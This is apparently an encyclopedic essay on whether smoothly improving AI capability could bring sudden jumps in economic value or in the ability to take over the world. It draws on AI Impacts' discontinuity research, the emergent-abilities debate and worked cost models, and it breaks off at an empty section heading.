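# The payoff-thresholds argument: how smooth AI progress could still yield sudden value

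## What the argument says and where it comes from

According to the payoff-thresholds argument, the usefulness of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could rise all at once even if the systems improve at a steady rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) illustrates this with boats. Shipbuilders make boats a little better each year, without any abrupt jump in speed or range. For many years, no boat can reach the next island. Then one more improvement, no bigger than the others, makes the trip possible and opens the island to trade or conquest.

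The example depends on the difference between technical metrics and value metrics. A technical metric tracks what a technology can do: how far a boat sails, how fast a bullet flies, how many questions an AI system gets right on a benchmark test. A value metric tracks something people want for its own sake or will pay for, such as economic value or cost-effectiveness. Many measures fall in between. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical technology trends, grades metrics by how much of the purpose of the work they capture. It classes ship size as a "feature", which is good to have but far from the whole purpose of shipbuilding. Cotton ginned per person per day comes closer to the purpose of a cotton gin, and the real price of books comes closer still to overall value. On that scale, most AI benchmarks would be near ship size, and the cost of getting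 a real job done would be near the price of books.

AI Impacts gives the payoff-thresholds argument only two sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. AI ability, on technical metrics, improves continuously. Each system is somewhat better than the last, in line with the past trend.
2. People care about ability mostly for what it brings. AI Impacts names two such payoffs, economic value and the ability to take over the world. Both depend on technical ability, but neither has to rise in proportion to it.
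3. There may be a payoff threshold, a level of ability just above which the payoff is much larger than just below it.
4. If steadily improving AI crosses such a level, the payoff jumps although the ability does not.
5. So smooth progress on technical metrics does not guarantee smooth change in economic value or in who can dominate whom.

The conclusion is only that smooth AI progress could produce a sudden jump in value. A forecast would also require evidence that a threshold of this kind lies ahead of AI, and that nothing will blunt the jump when AI reaches it.

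The two payoffs also differ. Economic value adds up over many buyers and tasks, so it can grow in small amounts. The ability to take over the world looks more like the boat's problem, since a group with almost enough power to overcome everyone else does not get almost all of the world. A threshold is therefore more plausible for takeover, at least on its face, and an argument for a threshold in one payoff does not automatically apply to the other.

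### The AI Impacts review

AI Impacts is a research project that gathers evidence on the long-term effects of advanced AI. It published the review on 23 February 2018 and revised it until May 2020. The "AGI" in the review's title stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Katja Grace, who ran the project, explained the review's purpose in a short post on 24 February 2018, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). The post starts from the question of whether advanced AI will let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. Researchers had built up many arguments about this over the years, often in private conversation, and Grace was disappointed by how rarely the debate changed anyone's mind. She thought a written list of the arguments would be a good start.

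A list of reasons to expect sudden progress bears on that question because Grace thinks a takeover is possible without a step change in anything, but less likely. According to the review, a sudden jump would also make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. AI Impacts thinks that outcome arguably requires a large jump of some kind.

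The review uses "jump" to mean a discontinuity, which is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. The review's example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and rates them, and AI Impacts found a discontinuity in its ratings in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress.

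AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity by dividing the new progress by the past yearly rate, then subtracting the years that passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and anything above that "large".

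With invented numbers for the boats, the measure gives very different results for the two kinds of metric. Suppose the range of boats has grown by one kilometre a year and the next island is 30 kilometres away. When range goes from 29 to 30 kilometres, the discontinuity in range is zero. Suppose also that yearly income from boats has been growing by two units a year, and that the first crossings raise it by 200 units in the year boats reach the island. The discontinuity in income is then 99 years.

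Such figures depend a good deal on judgement, because researchers have to decide whether the past trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and when it began. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace called the definition "kind of vague" because it is not quite clear what counts as progress happening in one go. AI Impacts later revised its chess example. *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at four years, dates it to 2008, and attributes part of it to faster computers that the Swedish testers introduced at the same time as a strong new program. Both the original and revised figures are well below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as worth noting.

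In its review, AI Impacts excludes metrics that go from zero to something for the first time, since every new product does this. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which is an infinitely large discontinuity on the years-of-progress measure but is uninformative. "Voyages to the next island" is the same kind of metric, so the boat example shows an interesting jump only if the jump appears in a broader measure with a history, such as the islanders' income. In a separate entry on technologies that "start high", AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would nearly always show up in a broad measure like that, for instance in how well people can turn resources into profit. Someone who uses the payoff-thresholds argument therefore cannot just point to a thing AI fails to do today and will manage tomorrow. The gain must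 be large compared with what people were already achieving by other means.

AI Impacts begins the review by asking how often large discontinuities happen in technology generally, and answers that they are rare on measures people care about. It then goes through eleven arguments that AI will be an exception, of which "Payoff thresholds" is the tenth. Each entry gives the argument, the counterarguments, and a "status" paragraph with AI Impacts' current opinion and, in most cases, the findings that would change that opinion.

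In the entry's status paragraph, AI Impacts writes, "This argument currently seems weak." One counterargument is that a large expected payoff should attract spending until the cost offsets much of the gain. Another is that AI Impacts knew of few large jumps in technical or value metrics. But AI Impacts bases its judgment mainly on a different point. Even if jumps in value turned out to be common, the argument would be only mildly stronger, because it does not explain why AI should be especially prone to them when boats also have thresholds, and guns or batteries might. In the review's next entry, the proposed reason is that the level of human ability is itself a threshold, but AI Impacts finds that argument weak as well.

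The "only mildly stronger" judgement makes sense given that AI Impacts was asking whether AI is *more* likely than other technologies to bring a discontinuity. If value often jumped for all sorts of inventions, a jump for AI would be more likely too, but only because jumps were more common in general. For someone who just wants to know whether the value of AI will jump, that evidence counts in full, so frequent jumps in value would help the argument more than AI Impacts allows.

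AI Impacts is less firm about the review as a whole. It describes the arguments for a discontinuity as "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and calls the matter "an open question" because many people who have thought about it disagree. Grace's post, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, is similarly tentative. She had not yet found any of the arguments that compelling, but many thoughtful people gave a substantial probability to a sudden, localised takeoff, so she was "probably missing things". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one. The list changed some readers' minds, mostly toward its verdict. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the post reported moving "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though admittedly from a position of ignorance.

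### Earlier statements

The idea is about sixty years older than the review. In December 1958 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a lecture for IBM on machines that imitate networks of nerve cells. IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good wrote that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He reasoned that, if so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short.

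Good did not define the critical size, but the phrase suggests nuclear fission, where a chain reaction dies out below a certain point and sustains itself above it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses fission to make the same point about recent AI.

Good's inference is missing a step. A threshold in usefulness explains why there would be no very good machine beforehand, but not why the machines just past it should be *exceedingly* good, when one might expect them to be barely worth having, or why there should soon be so many. Something else has to keep improving the machines after the threshold. One candidate appears in the preceding paragraph of the lecture, where Good says that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. But he doesn't connect this idea to his remark about usefulness.

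Good thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Presumably the simulations would be of some use well before anyone had built a full mechanical brain. If so, Good thought research could fill part of the gap below the critical size with machines of moderate value.

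The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different version forty years later in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which argues that once AI reaches human level, AI far beyond human level will soon follow. He reasons that AIs would help build better AIs, faster processors would speed up existing AIs, and engineers might copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training. Another of his reasons concerns payoffs, since he expects the marginal utility of further improvements to "skyrocket, causing funding to increase" when AI reaches human level.

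In Bostrom's version, human-level AI makes each further improvement worth much more, and funders notice and spend more, which speeds up research. The sudden change in value therefore causes the faster technical progress. In the AI Impacts version, value jumps while ability keeps improving at its old pace, and this requires no extra spending. Bostrom has the extra money arriving once AI reaches human level, whereas in AI Impacts' economic counterargument, investors see the payoff coming and spend in advance.

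It is also unclear whether Bostrom had a true threshold in mind. A rise in *marginal* utility means that each improvement adds more value than earlier ones did, which can happen without a sudden step. Later in the same paper, where he asks whether people will choose to build superintelligence, he writes that there are enormous economic payoffs at "every step along the road". His AI is therefore valuable throughout its development and later becomes much more so, whereas Good's mechanical brain is nearly useless until close to the end.

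### Self-improvement and the single insight

Two better-known arguments for sudden change have their own entries in the review, and people easily run them together with payoff thresholds.

According to the intelligence-explosion argument, human brains do most of the world's thinking and do not get much better at it, but AI could contribute to its own improvement, creating a feedback loop in which each advance makes the next one easier and quicker. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from the outside. It objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate the world.

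The other entry, which AI Impacts calls "one algorithm", is the possibility that intelligence is fundamentally simple. Researchers might then work out how it works in a few steps, perhaps only one, and AI's performance on technical metrics would suddenly rise a lot. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare.

Both of these arguments need ability itself to change in an unusual way, either accelerating through feedback or jumping because of a single insight. The payoff-thresholds argument needs neither, and the boats in the example improve at the same rate before and after the first landing. The mechanisms can also occur together. If AI became able to do AI research at some particular level of skill, that level could be both a payoff threshold and the start of a feedback loop. Grace made a related distinction in conversation with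 Filan, saying that a big jump in progress is "sort of distinct from an intelligence explosion", though an explosion might be getting under way after the jump.

Benchmark trends are some of the most common evidence about AI progress, but they have little bearing on the payoff-thresholds argument, which assumes that benchmark scores rise smoothly. Scores that stay on trend count against the idea that someone has just found a single key algorithm, and a trend that isn't getting steeper counts against a feedback loop already being at work. Neither result supports or refutes the payoff-thresholds argument. The relevant evidence is value metrics and any reasons to think that a large payoff comes at one particular level of ability.

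## How a smooth improvement can produce a jump, and what rising effort does to it

A steadily improving technology can bring a sudden payoff in two ways. The payoff may be all or nothing, so that it arrives only when ability reaches a certain level. Or the task may have many steps that must all go right, in which case the chance of success rises continuously but mostly within a narrow range of ability.

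### Indivisible payoffs

A boat that gets nine-tenths of the way to the next island earns its owner nothing, so the payoff is indivisible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the mathematics of such a threshold for AI benchmarks. Suppose a model has a hidden score z that grows slowly with its size s, as z = a log s + b. The benchmark score is 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z grows smoothly. If a buyer pays only for work above τ, the same formula describes a payoff threshold.

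*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, uses whole brain emulation as an example from AI itself. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. An emulation that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. The post calls this a case of "missing gears", because the other parts don't work until the last one is in place.

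Many steps like these tend to add up to gradual growth. If islands lie at 10, 12, 15 and 20 kilometres, each small gain in range opens one more island, and total trade grows in small amounts. The total jumps only if many thresholds lie at about the same level or one payoff is far larger than the rest.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If every step has the same chance p of going right, regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of finishing the job is p²⁰.

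| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | about 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | about 693 steps |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the job's success rate to only 12%. A further increase to 0.99, slightly smaller in percentage points, raises it to 82%.

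This curve has no jump, and how sudden the improvement looks depends on how fast p changes. If an AI system's error rate per step started at 20% and halved every year, its success rate on the whole job would go from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% in successive years. An employer would see a useless tool become fairly dependable in only four years, but with three years of mediocre versions in between.

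The last column of the table uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a model has probability p of getting each step right, the length of job it finishes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. They argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes that job length about ten times longer.

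Real models violate the assumption that steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns got worse as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but having them reason in writing before answering did. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. In that case, a change of method made ability itself jump, along with its value.

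The calculation also assumes that nobody catches mistakes, and easy checking makes the curve much less steep. At p = 0.90, the AI completes a five-step block correctly 59% of the time. If a person checks each block and has the AI redo the failures, the AI needs fewer than two attempts per block on average. With some supervision, it can nearly always finish a job that it would finish alone one time in eight.

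Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model of the cost of such checks. A firm can let AI do several steps in a row and pay a person to check only the final output. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and read only the report. Longer chains of AI steps need less checking but fail more often, so they are worthwhile only when the AI is reliable enough. In the model, small improvements in AI may therefore change little until, at some level of quality, the cheapest way to organise the work changes abruptly.

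The firm's costs do not jump at that point, however, because the firm switches exactly where the old and new arrangements cost the same. Costs then start to fall faster. Employees could therefore face an abrupt change in their jobs without a sudden jump in their employer's savings.

### Apparent leaps in language models

The same arithmetic played a part in an argument about "emergent abilities", abilities that seem absent from smaller language models and suddenly present in larger ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite three-digit addition as a striking case in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

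Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps came from the scoring. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, the score is roughly the accuracy per digit raised to the power of the number of digits, as with the 20-step job. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers on two arithmetic tasks by how many corrections each answer needed, the sharp rise became gradual. With more test questions, the small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required the output to match the target text exactly, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none.

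Later experiments showed that scoring is only part of the explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models partway through training. On two exam-style benchmarks, scores rose sharply once the models' average error at predicting text fell below a certain value, even under continuous measures. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times from different random starting points. The runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and a continuous measure did not remove the gap between them. According to Berti and colleagues, the probability of a successful run rose smoothly with size, so a single series of models can show a leap that an average over many runs would not. They also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,700 models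 that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

Some leaps seem to be real features of training, but the payoff-thresholds argument doesn't depend on them. It requires only that customers judge work by the kind of all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. A researcher who wants to forecast ability can switch to partial credit, but a customer often can't. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is out by 7,000, so the answer is useless to a bookkeeper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no studies of whether human judgement has such thresholds. Their paper gives reason to doubt sudden leaps in ability, but it also shows how value could leap without one.

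### The effort reply

If people can see a large payoff ahead, they have a reason to spend heavily to reach it. AI Impacts imagines that current guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Because a 500 m/s gun would sell for a hundred times as much, makers will keep putting effort into it until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The makers then gain little from the new gun, and buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price.

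Bullet speed, however, may have jumped from 100 to 500 metres a second. In the effort reply, therefore, the technical metric jumps without a jump in value net of cost, which reverses the pattern in the payoff-thresholds argument.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, describes a more general version. If a range of possible projects all get a little cheaper every year, then a project that is a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies might still be suddenly very good, but only if they were also very expensive.

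Whether crossing the threshold produces a large net gain depends on whether the money goes into making each unit or into one-off research. Suppose a gun is worth $100 to its user below the threshold and $10,000 above it. If each better gun costs $9,900 to make, a buyer who pays that price gains only $100. But suppose the obstacle is knowledge, and $10 million of research shows how to make the better gun for $100. If competition drives the price down to that cost, each buyer gains $9,900. With 10,000 buyers, that is $99 million at once, or $89 million after subtracting the cost of the research.

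The effort reply still partly works here, because research spending can also rise toward the size of the gain. A firm that expected to keep the whole $99 million would be willing to spend almost that much on the research, so it might start years earlier, when the problem was harder and more expensive to solve. Several firms in a race might spend $99 million between them. But this happens only if the inventor keeps the gain, and in the example competition gives it all to the buyers. A firm that foresaw this would have no commercial reason to spend even the $10 million. With a patent, the inventor could charge nearly $10,000 until the patent expired, and the buyers would get their windfall then.

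AI software is like the gun that costs $100 to make, because training a model is a large one-off expense and another copy costs almost nothing. But every copy needs computing power to run. An AI system that passed a threshold only by using enormous computation on each task would be more like the $9,900 gun, at least until computation got cheaper.

Elsewhere in its review, AI Impacts doubts that cheap copying could cause a jump. A new audio player can spread to a great many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts therefore thinks copying may amplify an existing discontinuity but could hardly create one. This is convincing if "slightly worse" also means slightly less valuable. At a payoff threshold it does not, because the previous version was almost as capable but worth only a hundredth as much. Cheap copying would then quickly bring the whole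 difference in value to many users.

The effort reply also assumes that people know where the threshold is. The gun makers know they need 500 metres a second, but AI developers have often been unable to predict how large a model must be to do a particular task well. It assumes, too, that more effort speeds up progress. If the next advance depends on a chance discovery, or on work that has to happen in sequence, extra money won't bring the threshold much closer.

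Even when all these conditions hold, the effort reply applies only to value net of cost. An army with guns above the threshold would have a great advantage over one with guns below it, however much the guns cost. The reply is therefore much weaker against a jump in the ability to take over the world than against a jump in economic value.

### Evidence from past technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where its past rate would have taken it, and another 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one of the large, clear jumps. AI Impacts had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general. The post *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found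 "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its rough guess is that about four of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded from the finished study that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Large, clear jumps made up an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. This slightly weakens the point about rarity, because AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress when it wrote its earlier review.

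The effort reply implies that value metrics should be smoother than technical ones. The study labels the two separately, and its results lean that way. Of 16 product features, such as ship size, 13 had at least one discontinuity, with an average of 4.6 per trend. Of six measures closer to a product's main purpose, only two had any, with an average of 0.3. But there were so few metrics of overall value that AI Impacts grouped them with other rare types, and its published summary gives no separate rate for them. The individual cases are also inconclusive. The real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier price history is too unclear to show whether this was a discontinuity. The evidence on the cost of ginning cotton was also unclear.

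The study contains real versions of the boat example. The speed and range of aeroplanes grew gradually after 1903, but no plane could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liner, because the record then reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts through most of its flight can't cross an ocean unless it is going extremely fast, so the first one that could cross was far faster than any plane. Grace thinks that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have forecast this jump. She asks whether such thresholds are common, but did not investigate. Both jumps were in the speed of a crossing, which is only part of its value.

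#### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts cites nuclear weapons in support of the effort reply. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT per unit of mass. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

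The early atomic bombs were probably no cheaper than TNT as a source of explosive energy. The page estimates that, in 2014 dollars, the bombs built by 1946 cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, including the Manhattan Project's development costs. Without those costs, one more bomb came to about $16,800 per ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. A very rough figure for American plans in 2013 is $400 per ton, so the large savings came after the jump in power.

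This fits the pattern that the effort reply implies, but the reply's explanation fits less well. Grace points out that a few years before the bomb, even physicists mostly thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the project earlier and rejected it as too expensive. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) she suggests that the bombs could have been much cheaper, but that the United States, at war, kept paying to get them sooner until they were about as cost-effective as older weapons. If so, effort did use up much of the gain, but only after people saw that the threshold could be reached. She describes these ideas as guesses.

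Energy per dollar is also a poor measure of what a government at war wants. The TNT price leaves out bomb casings, and one plane can deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same explosive power in ordinary bombs takes a fleet. Grace notes that the cost of delivery may therefore have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. If so, the jump would be bigger on a measure closer to what the government values.

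Nuclear weapons aren't a clean example of a threshold either. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and Grace argued that this ruled out weak early versions. A commenter on her post replied that small nuclear weapons are possible, and that the American Davy Crockett yielded the equivalent of about ten tons of TNT. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which would exist with or without a critical mass.

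### Cars and horses

People often use cars to argue against forecasting from smooth trends. Early cars were poor, and for years they changed little for anyone who made a living from horses. Then they became good enough and replaced horses. A forecaster who extrapolated from the steady improvement of horses would have been badly wrong about the future of transport, and a few bad cars would have given little warning.

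The usual answer is that a broader measure, such as people's ability to travel, may still have improved smoothly. New technologies often start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that travel by horse scores 100 and gains one point a year, while travel by car scores 10 and gains ten points a year. After ten years both score 110. A traveller who always uses the better option goes from 109 to 110 to 120 to 130, so the yearly gain rises from one point to ten, but the score doesn't leap. Car ownership could still go from rare to nearly universal in a few years.

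Land speed records followed this course. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined ones were not much faster, but the record, which had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, soon began to rise by 164 a year. AI Impacts has no similar case study of the switch from horses to cars, so the claim that ordinary travel improved smoothly during it is plausible but untested.

A sharp rise in the growth rate can also register as a jump. In the invented example, the first year after cars overtake horses brings ten points, or ten years of progress at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method that is a discontinuity of nine years, just too small for its list. If cars gained twelve points a year, the discontinuity would be eleven years and would make the list. This may partly explain why sharp changes in growth rate and discontinuities so often occurred together in AI Impacts' data. Fifteen of the 38 trends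 had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

The broader measure is right for judging how much travellers gained. It is less useful to a horse breeder, whose income depended on horses being better than the alternative and could collapse while travel improved smoothly.

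## Whether matching humans is a threshold

The payoff-thresholds argument depends on a reason to expect a threshold in AI that would not apply equally to boats or guns. AI Impacts considers one in its next entry, the "human-competition threshold". People do most of the world's thinking, so AI slightly worse than they are might be worth little, while AI slightly better might be worth a great deal. This jump in value would come from competition with people, even if no level of intelligence is special in itself. New technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread and important as human beings.

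AI Impacts finds this argument weak for two reasons. People differ in skill, so AI would overtake them at different times. AI's performance relative to any one person also varies by task, so it is unlikely to overtake that person all at once, unless an employer has to hire one or the other for everything. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters for almost every task.

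### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow, with a "village idiot" and Einstein close together on the scale of possible minds. Steadily improving AI would then pass one soon after the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence for a wide range. Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100.

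AI Impacts also warns that such differences are weak evidence about how hard it is to build better AI. Harmful mutations probably make some brains work worse than others, much as breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a part would make it better.

The time AI has taken to get from beginner to champion is more direct evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess. A program from 1957 probably played at beginner level, and no machine was rated above the best human until 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for draughts. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) counted about 21 years from beginner to high professional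 level.

The time AI takes to cross the range of human performance has varied more in tasks other than games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of a trained expert. The first system to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs was already just below expert level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says the remaining improvement took about ten years, although the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

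General-purpose models have moved faster than game programs did. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used technical and scientific benchmarks to place people and models on one scale. On its trend line, the best models passed average people in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in May 2025. They went from average to expert in less than two and a half years, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than chess was. But the top human performers were as far above the experts as the experts were above average people, and the trend would not reach them until October 2027. Most of the human groups also had only two to four data points.

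How AI compares with people also depends on the skill. The same group's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separated several kinds of ability. In late summer 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with educated non-specialists on long practical tasks, and probably still below experts on abstract puzzles.

Such gaps can take years to close. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicts that the length of tasks AI can complete will differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would take nearly six years to catch up in a field where it was a thousand times behind.

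### Replacing one worker

Even if AI overtook everyone at a job on the same day, the value of the work might not jump. Suppose a correctly done job is worth 100 to an employer and a botched one costs the employer 200. A person who never makes mistakes charges 50, and AI charges 1. The employer earns 50 per job with the person, and an average of 100p − 200(1 − p) − 1, or 300p − 201, with AI that succeeds with probability p.

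| AI success rate | Profit with AI | Profit with the person | Employer's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 48 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 50 | 34 |
| 1.00 | 99 | 50 | 49 |

The employer switches to AI once p passes about 0.84, and the gain from then on is 300p − 251. AI goes from doing none of the work to doing all of it, but the gain starts near zero and grows by 3 for each percentage point of reliability. A switch in who does the work therefore does not by itself create a jump in value. The switch also comes well before human parity, where p is 1, because AI is so much cheaper. Nothing special happens to the employer's profit at parity.

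The worker could lose an income of 50 overnight, or could keep the job for a while by accepting less. When p is 0.85, the employer would still prefer the person at a price below 46. Employers would switch to AI at different times for other jobs. They would switch at a success rate of about 0.67 if a mistake cost only 50, and at about 0.98 if it cost 2,000.

Value jumps only if something prevents AI from being used after it has become worth using. If a regulator banned AI from this job until its success rate reached 0.95, the employer's gain would go from 0 to 34 on the day the ban ended.

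### People filling the gaps

Employers don't usually have to choose between a person and AI for a whole job, because AI can do some tasks while a person does the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation.

Suppose a job consists of 100 equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does some of them almost instantly and for almost nothing. With 50 tasks automated, one person can finish twice as many jobs as before. With 90 automated, they can finish ten times as many, with 98 fifty times as many, and with 99 a hundred times as many. Output rises gradually at first because people still do most of the tasks, but when few are left, automating one more removes a large share of the remaining human work. Automating the first task adds only 1% to output, while automating the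 99th doubles it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general formula for AI research. If there are L human researchers and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much computing power is available. Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is close to zero, the formula gives nearly the same result as the calculation in the previous paragraph. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, so halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the limit about sixfold.

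People can also fill gaps by correcting AI's mistakes. Andre Infante, in *When will AI transform the economy*, models a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours and costs $18,000. A machine translation costs almost nothing to produce, but reviewing it costs $6,000, plus the cost of redoing each wrong sentence. If the firm publishes it unchecked instead, it loses an expected $50 in future business for every wrong sentence.

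These inputs give approximately the following results:

| Sentences the machine gets right | Cheapest method | Cost per book | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Person alone | $18,000 | 300 |
| 50% | Machine with review | $15,000 | 250 |
| 80% | Machine with review | $9,600 | 160 |
| 97% | Machine with review | $6,540 | 109 |
| 98% | Machine alone | $5,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | Machine alone | $250 | 0 |

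Infante reports that savings begin at just over 35% accuracy and reach about 20% of costs at 50% accuracy, close to the 17% in the table. The sharp change comes only near perfect accuracy, and it is sharpest for the translators, whose hours fall from over 100 to zero when accuracy passes about 97.4%. Costs do not jump there, since both methods cost about $6,500 at that point, but they fall to almost nothing over the last few percentage points. Infante notes that real sentences vary in difficulty, which would make even this change more gradual, and that the $50 penalty is arbitrary.

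The long middle stretch exists because reviewing a book costs a third as much as translating it. If reviewing cost the full $18,000, the firm would not benefit from the machine until it was about 93% accurate, and all the savings would come over the last seven percentage points.

Driving shows how needing a person can limit a system's value. AI Impacts points out that a computer that reacts quickly but cannot drive safely can't pass its speed on to a human driver. Infante adds that fewer errors raise a driver-assistance system's value only so far, because an alert person still has to sit in the car. Waymo, a self-driving car company, gave demonstration rides in 2010 but took about a decade and a half to remove the safety monitor. Its cars could then run all day with very little labour. But a reader of Infante's post noted that people still do some of the work remotely. At Cruise, another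 self-driving company, each monitor watched 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

### When firms reorganise

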